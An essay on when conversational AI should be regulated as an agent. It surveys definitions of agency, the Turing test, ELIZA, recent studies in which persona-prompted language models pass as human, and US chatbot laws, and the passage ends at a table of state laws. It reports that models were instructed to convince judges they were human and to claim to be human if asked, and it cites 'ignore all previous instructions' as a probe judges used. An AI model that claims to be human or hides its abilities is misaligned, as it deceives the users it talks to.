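# When a Chatbot Should Be Regulated as an Agent: Definitions, Behaviours and Duties

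## Interfaces, agents and the question for the law

A chatbot is a computer program that converses with a person in ordinary language, by text or voice. Companies have used chatbots for decades, mainly to answer customers' routine questions. In the 2020s most developers moved to large language models, which generate text after training on very large collections of writing, and people also began to turn to chatbots for help with homework, code, legal trouble and loneliness. Legislators in the European Union and the United States have since started to place duties on the companies behind these programs, such as telling users that they are talking to software.

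Any such duty needs a boundary, because search boxes and telephone menus also respond to people. No one proposes requiring banks to tell customers that a cash machine is not a person. A cash machine is an *interface*, a channel through which a person operates a service, with no conduct of its own that the law needs to address. A chatbot that a lonely user talks to every night is harder to describe that way, because the good or harm may lie in the replies themselves. A *regulable agent* is a system of that kind, whose own behaviour towards people triggers legal duties for the company that builds or runs it. *Conversational system* is the neutral term for a system that has not yet been classified as either.

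### How a chatbot is put together

The core component of a chatbot is the model, a very large set of numbers adjusted in training to produce a plausible continuation of a given text. On its own, the model keeps nothing from one reply to the next. The software around it makes a continuing conversation possible by sending the model the earlier messages along with each new one.

That software also places instructions before the user's words. Developers call these instructions the system prompt, and the user normally never sees them. They may limit the model to questions about deliveries, specify what should happen if a user mentions self-harm, or describe a *persona*, meaning the character, name and manner of the replies. (Developers can also train a persona into the model.) The software provides memory in much the same way, by saving facts from earlier conversations and inserting the relevant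 ones into later ones, so a user who mentioned a divorce in March may get a question about it in June.

Tools let the system affect things outside the conversation. The model produces a request in a fixed format. The software carries it out, for example by querying a database, and adds the result to the text that the model continues. When the software repeats this cycle until a job is finished, the product is roughly what companies now sell as an "AI agent".

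*A Scoping Review of the Ethical Perspectives on Anthropomorphising* (Ferrario, Vinay and colleagues, 2026) defines a conversational agent in the same way, as a language model that manages dialogue in real time and that developers can configure with a personality, memory and tools. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical customer-service system, which takes a query, searches a knowledge base, retrieves the customer's order history and writes a reply. It may also issue a refund or open a ticket for a member of staff.

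"The chatbot" can therefore mean the model, the finished product or, loosely, the company behind it, and a rule aimed at one of these can miss the others. An online shop may rent a model from one firm, buy the finished bot from another and put it on its website under the shop's own name. Nannini and colleagues explain that the EU's AI Act treats the model and the system built on it separately, with different obligations for each. The Act also distinguishes the *provider*, who develops the system, from the *deployer*, who uses it. *Operator* is a plainer word for whoever makes the system available to users. The Act does not define "agent".

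A rule that covers only the model applies to its developer, who may not know whether customers will use the model to track parcels or to play a boyfriend. Those products differ mostly in their instructions, persona, memory and tools. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) similarly argues that eleven official and academic frameworks confuse how capable a model is with what the surrounding software lets it do. By its account, a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while a smaller, older model that runs in a loop and can write to a database has a great deal. Whatever the law classifies, the duty must fall on a person or a company, because software cannot pay a fine or redesign itself.

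Three familiar kinds of system will serve as test cases. A shop's parcel-tracking bot asks for an order number, looks it up in the courier's records and reports where the parcel is. A general-purpose assistant answers questions on almost any subject, drafts letters and stores notes about its user from month to month. Some users also talk to it about their marriages. A companion app presents a character with a name, a face and a life story as a friend or partner, and sends the user a message if they have been silent for a day.

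### What computer scientists have meant by "agent"

Computer science is the obvious place to look for a boundary, but researchers there have argued about the word "agent" since well before language models and never agreed on a definition. In *Intelligent agents*, Wooldridge and Jennings (1995) cite the computer scientist Carl Hewitt's remark that the question "what is an agent?" is embarrassing for their field, just as "what is intelligence?" is for the rest of AI. They worried that without some discussion the word would lose its meaning.

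Their own answer comes in a weak and a strong version. In the weak version an agent is a system with four properties:

- autonomy: it operates without direct human intervention and has some control over its actions and internal state;
- social ability: it interacts with other agents, and possibly with people;
- reactivity: it perceives its environment and responds in good time to changes there;
- pro-activeness: it takes the initiative in pursuit of goals as well as responding.

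The parcel bot does reasonably well on the first three but fails the last, since it does nothing until a customer writes. The companion app sends unprompted messages, so it has at least a simple form of all four. In the strong version, researchers also describe or build the system in terms normally reserved for humans, such as belief, intention and obligation, and some add emotions or an animated face.

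Wooldridge and Jennings connect the strong version to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we can often predict a thing's behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. But this works for nearly anything. In an example they borrow from the computer scientist Yoav Shoham, one can coherently treat a light switch as a very cooperative agent that passes current whenever it believes we want it to. This sounds silly only because we already have a simpler, mechanical description. They therefore reserve "agent" for systems whose simplest consistent description requires mental terms. That rule is sensible for research but would be awkward in a statute, because a product's status would depend partly on how well the observer understands how it works. Very few people have a simple mechanical account of a language model, which the parcel bot may well use.

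Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, wanted a definition that would exclude ordinary software. They define an autonomous agent as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it over time "in pursuit of its own agenda", and in doing so affects what it will sense later. A payroll program takes input and produces output, but it fails the definition because its output does not normally change its next input, and because it runs once and then lies dormant until somebody calls it again. A spell checker that a writer starts by hand also fails, while one that corrects text as the writer types might pass. A thermostat passes outright, which they accept as normal at the edges of any definition.

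Chatbots give mixed results on these tests. A chatbot's output plainly affects its next input, because the user's next message is usually an answer to it. On continuity, the parcel bot looks more like the payroll program because it does nothing between messages, whereas the companion app keeps some process running that decides when to write. Franklin and Graesser also use spell checkers to show that a program's task does not settle whether it is an agent, so a blanket exemption for "customer service" could exempt some agents.

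They also treat personality as optional, although it is nearly the whole product in a companion app. Their list of properties for sorting agents into subclasses includes "character", meaning a believable personality and emotional state, alongside the ability to move between machines.

### The argument over control

The same dispute took a more practical form in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997), a debate held at two conferences about how people should work with computers. Ben Shneiderman, of the University of Maryland, defended direct manipulation, his 1982 term for designs in which the user points at visible objects and gets immediate, reversible results. He demonstrated a database that showed about 1,500 films as coloured dots, with sliders to narrow them down by length or popularity. He argued that users who can see and predict what the system will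 do can take responsibility for what they do with it.

Pattie Maes, of the MIT Media Lab, thought this would stop working as the web grew and computers reached people with no training, and that overloaded people would delegate tasks. Her software agents differed from existing programs in that they were personalised to the user, took initiative, kept running while the user did other things, and adapted as the user's interests changed. One of her examples was a program that sold a second-hand CD for its owner, asking $12 at first, with permission to go down to $9 over two months. Maes answered the charge that this meant surrendering control by saying that people also give up some control to a car mechanic, and don't mind as long as the car gets fixed.

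Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes said that an agent complements a good interface and cannot replace it, and Shneiderman accepted adaptive software as long as it stayed behind the interface. Maes based the distinction on initiative and delegation, while Shneiderman based it on whether the user could still predict and control the result.

In the debate, both speakers set aside the kind of system that legislators now worry about. Maes said that most software agents were not personified and did not even use natural language. Shneiderman called natural-language interaction and social interfaces such as Microsoft's BOB commercial failures, and warned that human-like presentation deceives users and weakens their sense of responsibility. An audience member objected that, according to research at Stanford, people cannot help treating a talking computer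 as a person. Both speakers responded by discussing the practical limits of speech technology and did not answer the objection.

In *Direct manipulation*, part of a retrospective on the Xerox Star computer, Johnson and Roberts observed that direct manipulation encourages people to think of a system as a tool, while natural language encourages them to think of it as an assistant or coworker. Ferrario and colleagues list the cues that have this effect in current chatbots: the word "I", verbs such as "understand", expressions of feeling, names, voices and avatars. On this evidence, offering a service through conversation changes how people see it, whatever the service does. This does not make the parcel bot a companion, but it does make conversation a less neutral design choice than a row of buttons.

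The debate over agents and direct manipulation has since reopened. Dinakar, Lieberman and Wu convened a workshop, *MIND (Mixed-Initiative Next-gen Design)*, on combining the two for language models. In *Intent by Discovery*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen still classifies AI chat as an interface, but a new kind in which the user states the outcome instead of issuing commands, and he adds that this shifts where decisions happen. Companies, however, market their products as agents. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) counts thousands of start-ups and large technology companies that advertised "agentic" products in 2025, though the label is weak evidence of what a product does.

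### Agency by degree

In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, Floridi and Sanders (2004) set three conditions for agency. A system must be interactive, meaning that it changes state in response to a stimulus; autonomous, meaning that it can change state without one; and adaptable, meaning that it can change the rules by which its states change. They add that whether a system meets these conditions depends on the "level of abstraction", the set of features an observer has chosen to look at.

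The qualification matters for chatbots because users and engineers observe different things. If the parcel bot sends a customer an unexpected message about a delay, it has acted without a stimulus as far as the customer can see, but an engineer who also sees the courier's database can tell that it responded to an update. The same is true of the assistant's memory. A user who asks the same question in March and in June and gets different answers sees a system whose rules have changed, while the developer sees the same model with different text in front of it. For consumer protection, there is some reason to prefer the customer's level, since that is where people form beliefs about what they are dealing with, although fault is easier to find at the engineer's level.

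In *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025) almost entirely abandon the single line between agents and other systems. After comparing seven definitions from computer science, including Franklin and Graesser's, they score systems from 0 to 5 on four scales. Autonomy is the capacity to act without outside direction, efficacy is causal effect on the environment, and generality is the breadth of tasks. Goal complexity runs from one simple aim, through many subgoals that the system must balance and put in order, to goals it generates for itself. A system with no goals, or no ability to affect its surroundings, is not an agent, but above that minimum agency is a matter of degree.

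| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays the board game Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Both language models in the table are now old, and they differ in more than their tools, so comparing them can't isolate what the tools contribute. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also argue that the same base model has a different profile once developers add tools, memory or reasoning, or release it to hundreds of millions of users. They recommend reassessing agents for each deployment. This is probably the most useful idea in their paper for a regulator, because it focuses assessment on the product in its actual setting.

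The efficacy scale is less helpful for conversation. It combines how much a system can change with where it acts, and it ranks physical environments above "mediated" ones, where the system has effects only through what people do. A robot vacuum cleaner, with a minor effect on a physical room, would score 3, while a companion app that only talks would score 2 if its effect also counted as minor. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel concede that the weights may need adjusting, and they mention that people may form one-sided attachments to AI agents. But a regulator who used the scale to set inspection priorities would still rank the vacuum cleaner above the companion app.

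Osmond and Jego reject degrees of autonomy. They argue that a system becomes agentic when its developers move from a single pass through the model to a repeating loop with tools, a structural difference that no sliding scale captures. They are right that the loop matters for systems that move money or delete files. But their test gives an odd result for companion apps. It excludes an app with no tools, however attached its users become, yet may include a parcel bot that repeatedly queries a database.

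Most of these writers either treat agency as a matter of degree or draw a sharp line and admit that it blurs. The larger problem is that they measure how far software can act without supervision. Initiative, persistence and tools are the right things to count for that purpose, but a law about conversation must also address what a system leads people to believe and feel. That can go badly wrong even in software with very little agency in the computer scientist's sense. Such a law can usefully borrow initiative and memory from the older definitions, but not a score for agency.

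### Duties for whom?

"Regulable agent" could also mean a system that can itself bear duties, as a person or a company can. Philosophers still debate whether any software could qualify, and the debate involves free will, understanding and mental states. Floridi and Sanders tried to avoid these issues by separating moral agency from responsibility. On their account, an artificial agent can do good or evil, meaning that its actions respect or cross some threshold, without having a mind or being responsible for anything.

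A reply, *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), uses their own method to argue that this does not excuse designers. It considers whether a program that rewrites itself could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it, contrasts the user's view of the system with the designer's, and concludes that the designer remains responsible.

Shneiderman and Maes initially agreed on little else, but both held people responsible for what software agents do. Shneiderman complained that talk of intelligent, autonomous agents encourages the press to treat the computer as the responsible party, when the cause of a failure is always a programmer or an operator. Maes said that people should take responsibility for the agents they delegate to, and saw no special problem compared with other software. Maes had been less relaxed two years earlier. In a 1995 interview quoted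 by Rogers in *AI Agents Are Here. How Much Should We Let Them Do?*, Maes predicted that people would question who is responsible when, for instance, an agent buys something its owner does not want.

An accident at the 1997 debate illustrates the point. A colleague took photographs with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and nearly all came out blurred because the camera had focused on the poster behind the stage. Shneiderman later blamed himself for poor instructions, the colleague as the direct user, and perhaps the manufacturer for a design that gave no warning, but he didn't blame the camera.

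The legal question is when a chatbot's conduct should create duties for the people who build or run it. Answering it does not require deciding whether machines have minds or granting them legal personality. Legal systems have long made owners pay for damage their dogs cause, without supposing that the dogs themselves have legal duties. Different duties can also have different *triggers*, the properties or events that bring them into force. Nannini and colleagues list the AI Act's transparency article among the rules that customer-service agents activate, so a shop may have to tell customers that even a bot handling parcel queries is automated. It would be strange to require the same shop to monitor customers for romantic attachment to the bot.

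A legislator who accepts this framing faces a series of decisions, each of which depends on the one before. The law should classify the system as the operator offers it, with its instructions, persona and memory in place, because the bare model could become any of the three examples. Before writing anything else, the drafter has to accept or reject an old and tempting criterion, which is whether a system can pass for human. This criterion comes from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950, and ELIZA, a very simple program of 1966, showed how readily people credit software with understanding. The drafter then chooses a definition and checks it against products people actually use. It makes sense to ask which behaviours should bring which duties only after the class of systems is settled. The main candidates are deception, the fostering of dependency, and manipulation. The legislator must then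 choose tests, because a duty that nobody can test for is unenforceable, and decide which company is responsible when a system fails one.

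## Whether passing for human should count: the imitation game

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing described a test of whether a machine can pass for human, and language models now pass it under some conditions. The way they pass is a good reason to keep the test out of a statute, and Turing wanted to know something different from what a legislator wants to know. Still, a legislator who wants a single boundary might well put it around systems that people cannot tell from a human, because that criterion needs no theory of agency, a laboratory could apparently check it, and it matches a common fear of talking to a chatbot without knowing it.

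### Turing's game

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) starts with a game for three people. A man and a woman sit in one room, and an interrogator in another room, who knows them only as X and Y, asks questions to work out which is which. They type their answers so that their voices don't identify them. The man tries to make the interrogator guess wrong, so if asked about his hair he may describe a woman's haircut. The woman tries to help the interrogator. Turing thought she would probably do best to tell the truth, though insisting that she is the woman doesn't help, because the man can type the same thing.

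A machine then takes the man's part, and Turing asks whether the interrogator will decide wrongly as often as before. He meant this to replace the question "Can machines think?", which he thought too meaningless to discuss. He said that settling the original question by looking at how people ordinarily use the words would amount to taking an opinion poll.

The paper is vague about who plays against the machine. In the first description the rival is still a woman, and perhaps the machine is supposed to imitate a woman too, but in a later passage the rival is a man. Most researchers have settled on a simpler version in which one human and one machine each try to convince the interrogator that they are the human.

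Turing also predicted that in about fifty years a computer with a storage capacity of about a billion binary digits (roughly 125 megabytes) would play so well that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying it correctly after five minutes. This is a forecast about machines around the year 2000, as *Who are you?* (2026) points out, and is separate from the test's criterion, although people often quote it as the pass mark. The criterion depends on how often the man fools the interrogator, which Turing did not estimate.

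Turing admitted that the game might be unfair to machines. A man pretending to be a computer would give himself away at once by his slow arithmetic, and a machine that thinks in its own way might likewise lose. To win, a machine therefore has to hide what it is good at. In one of Turing's sample exchanges, the witness is asked to add 34957 and 70764, waits about thirty seconds and answers 105621, which is wrong by a hundred. Turing says elsewhere in the paper that a machine programmed for the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose. This makes the game awkward to use for consumer protection, because a machine does well at it by misleading the person it is talking to.

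### What a pass is supposed to prove

Philosophers have mostly argued about whether a machine that passes the test would be thinking. *The Turing Test*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, sorts interpretations of the test into three groups. Behaviourists hold that thinking is nothing more than behaving like a thinker. On the inductive view, passing is good evidence that the machine has the relevant inner workings. On the response-dependence view, a machine thinks if we react to it as a thinking thing during the game.

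John Searle's Chinese room (1980) is the best-known attack on the behaviourist view. Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the characters by their shapes, copies out the characters the rules prescribe and passes them back. If the rulebook is good enough, the people outside will think they are corresponding with a native speaker, yet Searle understands none of it. He argues that a computer running a program is in the same position, so running a program cannot be enough for understanding. A common answer, which *The Meta-Turing Test* (2022) repeats, is that the whole system understands Chinese even if the man inside does not. Searle replied that he could memorise the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not understand Chinese.

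A regulator doesn't need to settle this dispute, because the people outside the room are wrong about who is answering them whichever side is right. The dispute matters in one narrower case, when the character in a companion app tells its user "I understand how you feel". If Searle is right, that sentence is false even for a user who knows that software produced it. But a regulator could still ask what grounds the operator has for making the claim without needing a theory of understanding.

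In 1981 Ned Block objected to the test by describing a machine that plainly has no thoughts. Its programmers write down and store every sensible conversation short enough to fit into the test. When the judge types a line, the machine finds a stored conversation that opens with that line and prints the next line. When the judge replies, it finds a conversation that begins with all three lines, and it continues this way until the test ends. The machine would converse as sensibly as its programmers, but Block thought it had the intelligence of a toaster. *Rethinking Turing's test and the philosophical implications* (Proudfoot, 2020) reports that he later conceded that nobody could build it, because there are too many conversations to store.

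Much smaller versions do exist. A parcel-tracking bot may only print replies that staff wrote months ago, and a customer who reads "Let me just check that for you" may well think somebody has just typed it. Any harm from this mistake is the same whether the line came from a table or a language model. Block used his example to show that inner workings matter to intelligence, but it also shows that they matter little to whether a system has misled someone.

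Dennett's intentional stance, the practice of predicting a thing's behaviour from its supposed beliefs, leads to nearly the opposite conclusion about machines. *Deceptive Appearances* (Wheeler, 2020) quotes his claim that being reliably predictable in this way is "all there is to being a true believer". On that view, there would be a strong case for attributing real beliefs to a machine that held up under long and varied questioning.

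The stance is useful to a regulator mainly as a warning that people can describe a chatbot in mental terms without being deceived by it. A customer who says of the parcel bot "it thinks I live in Leeds" is predicting its next message, probably correctly, and nobody has deceived them. A companion-app user who expects the character to sound hurt after a week's silence may also be predicting correctly, because the developer wrote the character that way. Surveys that ask whether users describe a chatbot in mental terms will therefore count many people who know exactly what it is.

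The philosopher Diane Proudfoot's interpretation, first published in 2013, is more promising for the law because it includes the observer in the criterion. Proudfoot starts from the game's odd design. Someone who only wanted to test a machine's behaviour would set it tasks, and would not need a human rival or deception. The game records whether the interrogator makes a mistake. She also relies on a 1948 report in which Turing called intelligence an "emotional concept" and wrote that whether we regard something as intelligent depends as much on our own state of mind and training as on the thing itself.

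Proudfoot compares this with a familiar theory of colour, on which a thing is red if it looks red to normal people in normal conditions. She reads Turing as holding that a computer thinks if it appears intelligent to an average interrogator, in a game with no restriction on topics, in the actual world. The actual-world condition excludes Block's machine. Wheeler agrees that Turing held this kind of view but thinks Proudfoot has the wrong version of it. On Wheeler's version, our reactions fix what the word "intelligence" refers to, but there may be more to intelligence than they reveal.

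A drafter could borrow the structure without taking a side. It specifies a type of observer, a set of conditions and a response, much like the consumer law test of whether a practice would mislead a reasonable person. The response would have to change, though, because many people think their AI assistant is brilliant while knowing that it is software. Choosing the observer is harder. In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot explains that the interrogator must be average, meaning not an expert on machines, because the test involves ordinary conversation. But a legislator may be most worried about a twelve-year-old child or a confused eighty-year-old man, and an average observer represents neither.

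The philosophical dispute over the imitation game continues even though machines can now play it. Rapaport (2026), in *Has AI Succeeded?*, describes some people who believe that language models have passed and are therefore showing signs of intelligence, others who agree that the models have passed but deny that they are intelligent, and others who deny that they have passed. Rules about what companies may tell their customers can't reasonably wait for this dispute to be settled.

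### ELIZA and the people who knew what it was

Whether a system misleads anyone about being human matters, but the history of ELIZA suggests that a regulator who asks only that question will miss a large part of the problem.

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA in 1966 as a program for studying conversation between people and computers in ordinary English. It searches the user's sentence for keywords and picks the one with the highest rank. It then uses a template to split the sentence around that word and fits the pieces into a stock reply, changing "my" to "your". If it finds no keyword, it prints something neutral, such as "Please go on", or returns to an earlier remark. Its best-known script imitates a psychotherapist who turns the patient's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum chose that role because a therapist can hold a conversation while showing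 almost no knowledge of the world. A patient who mentions a boat trip and hears "Tell me about boats" will assume that the therapist has some reason for asking.

Weizenbaum reported that some people were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human. He expected an explanation to change their minds, because he thought a program stops seeming magical once someone explains in plain language how it works. Proudfoot quotes a similar remark from Turing's 1948 report, that we are little tempted to imagine intelligence in something whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

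By 1976, when he published *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum had changed his mind about how much it helps users to know that ELIZA is a program. His secretary had watched him work on it for months and certainly knew what it was, but after a few exchanges with it she asked him to leave the room. When he suggested recording conversations with ELIZA so that he could read them, people accused him of spying on their most intimate thoughts. Some psychiatrists proposed using such programs to treat patients, which appalled him. Researchers now use "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to read human qualities into the output of a simple program.

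These are anecdotes, and the secretary may only have wanted privacy, as people do when they write in a diary. Better evidence came from Byron Reeves and Clifford Nass at Stanford, who collected their experiments in *The Media Equation* (1996). This is very likely the research that the audience member brought up in the 1997 debate between Shneiderman and Maes. In one experiment, people worked with a computer and then rated how well it had done. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer gave it higher ratings than those who used a different one, just as people are kinder about a colleague's work when the colleague asks. The participants were used to computers, and they denied that they would ever be polite to one. Reeves and Nass concluded that people automatically respond to machines socially, without believing there is a person inside.

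The effect may fade with familiarity. In 2023, Evelien Heyselaar repeated the politeness experiment with desktop computers, found no sign of the effect, and suggested that it might hold only for new kinds of technology. Chatbots' influence on people may also weaken in time, but companion-app developers have a strong commercial reason to keep making their characters better company, which nobody has been doing with desktop computers.

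A conversational system can harm people by deceiving them about what it is, but it can also harm people who know they are talking to software. Someone who sends money to a lonely widower on a dating site would presumably stop on learning that the widower is a program, so telling them the truth would prevent the harm. Other people may confide in a system, defer to it or give up an evening with friends for it while knowing what it is. Weizenbaum's secretary knew ELIZA was a program, yet she would still have lost privacy she cared about if he had been recording her. A legal rule that applies only when people mistake software for a human would not cover cases like hers. Most companion-app users are probably in her position, since the apps generally advertise themselves as AI.

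### Language models play the game

*Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026; first circulated in 2025) reports the most thorough recent version of the game, which included ELIZA as one of the machines. Jones and Bergen recruited 126 undergraduates at the University of California San Diego and 158 people through Prolific, a website that pays research participants. Each person played eight rounds, four as the interrogator and four as the human witness. The interrogator exchanged messages with a human and a machine side by side on a split screen for up to five minutes, then decided which was the human. After exclusions, 1,023 games remained.

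Jones and Bergen gave the language models two kinds of prompt. In the short prompt, they told the model that it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the interrogator that it was human, and they included the rules of the game and some recent news. The persona prompt also described a character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen then ran a second experiment with fifteen-minute games, using GPT-5 in place of GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had withdrawn. The table gives the share of games in which the interrogator picked the machine as the human. Guessing would produce 50 per cent.

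| Witness | Undergraduates, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5, persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, short prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
| GPT-4.5, short prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, short prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

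With the persona, interrogators picked GPT-4.5 over the actual human in nearly three games out of four. With the short prompt, which gave the model the same goal, they picked it in 36 per cent. The difference comes from a paragraph or so describing a shy young person who uses slang. Any claim that GPT-4.5 does or doesn't pass for human therefore needs to specify the instructions. Jones and Bergen add that a model with no instructions would fail simply because it would admit to being AI. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Jones describes the test as "a game about lying for the models". On this evidence, systems like these pass because somebody, usually the operator in a commercial product, has set them up to pass.

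The 73 per cent figure shows roughly what a determined operator could achieve but says little about the average chatbot, because Jones and Bergen chose this persona and these models after trying five prompts on seven models. They also concede that the human witnesses might have done as well if told to play an introverted nineteen-year-old. *Who are you?* notes that in an earlier experiment the best GPT-4 prompt convinced people in 49.7 per cent of games, against 66 per cent for real humans. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (2024), the figure for GPT-4 was 54 per cent. Both experiments used a version that was easier for the machine, with only one witness, so the interrogator had no human to compare it with.

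The result also depends on who is judging. LLaMa with the persona convinced 65 per cent of the Prolific interrogators but only 45 per cent of the undergraduates, who could ask a supposed fellow student about campus life. Yet Jones and Bergen found no personal characteristic that consistently predicted who would do well. Knowing more about language models didn't help, nor did frequent chatbot use. This is a problem for relying on public education. The interrogators who did best typed nonsense or wrote things like "ignore all previous instructions", which few customers would do when asking about a late parcel.

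A later test in Finnish had a similar result. In *Cultural Competence in Context*, Segersven and Henttonen (2026) ran the three-party game and predicted that ChatGPT 5.2 would fail, because it had presumably seen much less Finnish than English in training. They asked the model to write its own prompt, which included an instruction to claim to be human if asked. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right 17 times, wrong 16 times and undecided three times. Many judges treated colloquial Finnish as a sign of a human author, but the model was usually the one writing colloquially, and judges who used that clue were right in two of the 23 rounds of questioning where they relied on it.

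Language models have been less convincing in other tests. Segersven and Henttonen cite a test among rock climbers in which a language model knew the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear. Jones and Bergen mention three-party tests of older models in which interrogators identified the machine more than 90 per cent of the time. The differing results are compatible if passing depends on the model, the judges and the instructions.

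There is less evidence about the effect of the time limit. LLaMa's rate among Prolific participants was lower in the fifteen-minute games than in the five-minute ones, but different people took part, and within the longer games the number of messages made no difference to accuracy. The Finnish games lasted between 30 and 100 minutes, though the judges asked only about five questions on average. These games are weak evidence about the months-long conversations people have with companion apps.

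Putting "passes" into a statute also raises a statistical problem. In both studies, a machine passes if judges do not do significantly better than chance. A pass is therefore a failure to detect a difference, and small studies often miss real differences. With only 36 games, the Finnish results do not rule out that judges are right about twice as often as they are wrong. Jones and Bergen guard against this by including ELIZA, which their interrogators reliably caught, and by showing that they judged GPT-4.5 to be human significantly more often than chance. If passing brought duties, a company would have no reason to be so careful. It could test its product with a dull prompt and suspicious judges, then report that the product had failed.

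Even a fair test would sort the three example systems badly. The parcel bot would lose the game in seconds, probably because it would ask the interrogator for an order number. It may still pass for a member of staff called Emma on the shop's website, because customers there aren't trying to detect a machine, whereas Jones and Bergen's interrogators knew that one of their two witnesses was one. The companion app might win easily, but its users already know that it is a machine. The general-purpose assistant could win or lose depending on a few lines in its system prompt.

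### From a test to a rule

Several writers accept Turing's idea that machines might pass as people but want to prevent it. The computer scientist Toby Walsh made an early proposal to do so in *Turing's Red Flag* (2015; journal version 2016), named after the Victorian law that required someone carrying a red flag to walk in front of a motor vehicle. Walsh's law would require developers to design autonomous systems so that people are unlikely to mistake them for anything else, and would require the systems to identify themselves at the start of any interaction. *The Meta-Turing Test* observes that this is in direct tension with a game that invites engineers to build machines that pass.

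Walsh was thinking about driverless cars as much as chatbots, and was surprised that Nevada's 2011 law on autonomous vehicles did not require the cars to identify themselves. Walsh rejected the objection that it was too early to worry, answering that such cars were only a few years away and that machines would fool us long before they could act like us. ELIZA had already proved the latter. Walsh also accepted that society might repeal the proposed law once AI systems became normal, as it had repealed a similar law on motor cars.

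The duty to identify is easy to draft, and disclosure laws have since adopted versions of it. The design duty is much harder to apply because whether people are likely to mistake a system for a human depends on who they are and what they expect, as the undergraduates and the Prolific participants showed. A developer could not know in advance whether a pleasant recorded voice on a delivery hotline broke the law. Neither duty would have made a difference to Weizenbaum's secretary, who already knew she was talking to a program.

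In *Deceitful Media* (2021), the media historian Simone Natale uses the term "banal deception" for the everyday illusions that technologies create with their users' cooperation. For example, people say "thank you" to a voice assistant with a human name and a friendly tone, even though they never think it is a person. Natale argues that banal deception matters more than the spectacular kind because it is useful to people and so ordinary that they stop noticing it. This is a good explanation of why a label that says "AI" changes less than one might hope.

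Banal deception is, however, far too broad a legal category. It would include the parcel bot's "Sorry about that!", the companion character's declarations of love, and arguably every cartoon with a talking animal. People who go along with an illusion because they enjoy it have not obviously been wronged. A regulator would need to identify the cases where the illusion leads users to act against their own interests, but then the reason to regulate would be the harm, and calling it "deception" would add little.

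In "The Problem With Counterfeit People" (*The Atlantic*, 2023), Dennett argued that governments should outlaw making fake people as they outlaw making fake money, with severe penalties for the makers and for anyone who passes the fakes on. He thought that we adopt the intentional stance towards anything that talks sensibly, and that even experts find this almost impossible to resist. He concluded that counterfeit people would destroy the trust on which society depends, as enough forged notes would destroy a currency. Jones and Bergen take up the comparison and add that artificial companions might displace real ones, and that relying on them could give the companies that control them power over users' opinions.

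Dennett was right to aim the penalties at people and companies. His comparison with counterfeit money also fits scams and fake crowds on social media, where the damage depends on somebody accepting the fake as genuine. But a banknote marked SPECIMEN is not a counterfeit, and by the same reasoning neither is a companion app that says on every screen that its character is artificial. Such an app could still cause the harms that Jones and Bergen add, because a user can neglect friends or absorb a company's opinions without believing that the character is human. To cover that app, a legislator has to define it by its purpose, its abilities or its behaviour in conversation.

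## Three ways to define a regulated chatbot

The Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit that works on data protection and AI, surveyed American bills in *The Chatbot Moment* (2026). The survey sorts definitions of companion chatbots by whether they depend on the developer's intent, the system's capability or its behaviour. A *functional definition*, which the Forum calls intent-based, classifies a system by what it was designed, intended or marketed to do. A *capability-based definition* classifies it by what it is able to do, regardless of its maker's intent. An *interaction-based definition*, which the Forum calls behaviour-based, classifies it by what it does in conversation, such as remembering the user or asking about feelings.

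Commentators use the word "functional" loosely. In its chart of the bills, the Forum's *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) describes some bills as defining chatbots "by function" when the test is whether the software gives unscripted replies to open-ended input. That is a capability test, because anyone can check it without knowing what the software is for.

Each kind of definition requires different evidence. To apply a functional test, a regulator needs the company's design documents and advertisements. A capability test requires someone to try the product, and an interaction test requires records of what the product has done with users.

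### Counting the laws

Published counts of the American laws differ, mostly because they cover different things and were made at different times. The Future of Privacy Forum lists five states that enacted chatbot laws in 2025: California, New York, New Hampshire, Utah and Maine. *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) counted eleven states in June 2026, with a bill in Hawaii awaiting the governor's signature. Hawaii's law was in force by 1 September, when *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) counted twelve. Only California and New York are on both the Forum's list and the list of twelve. Tobey and colleagues put Utah and Maine among the states with laws that deal only with mental-health bots, and leave out New Hampshire.

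| Type of law | States |
|---|---|
| Companion or general chatbots, already in force | California, Hawaii, New York |
| Companion or general chatbots, taking effect in 2027 | Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska, Oregon, Rhode Island, Washington |
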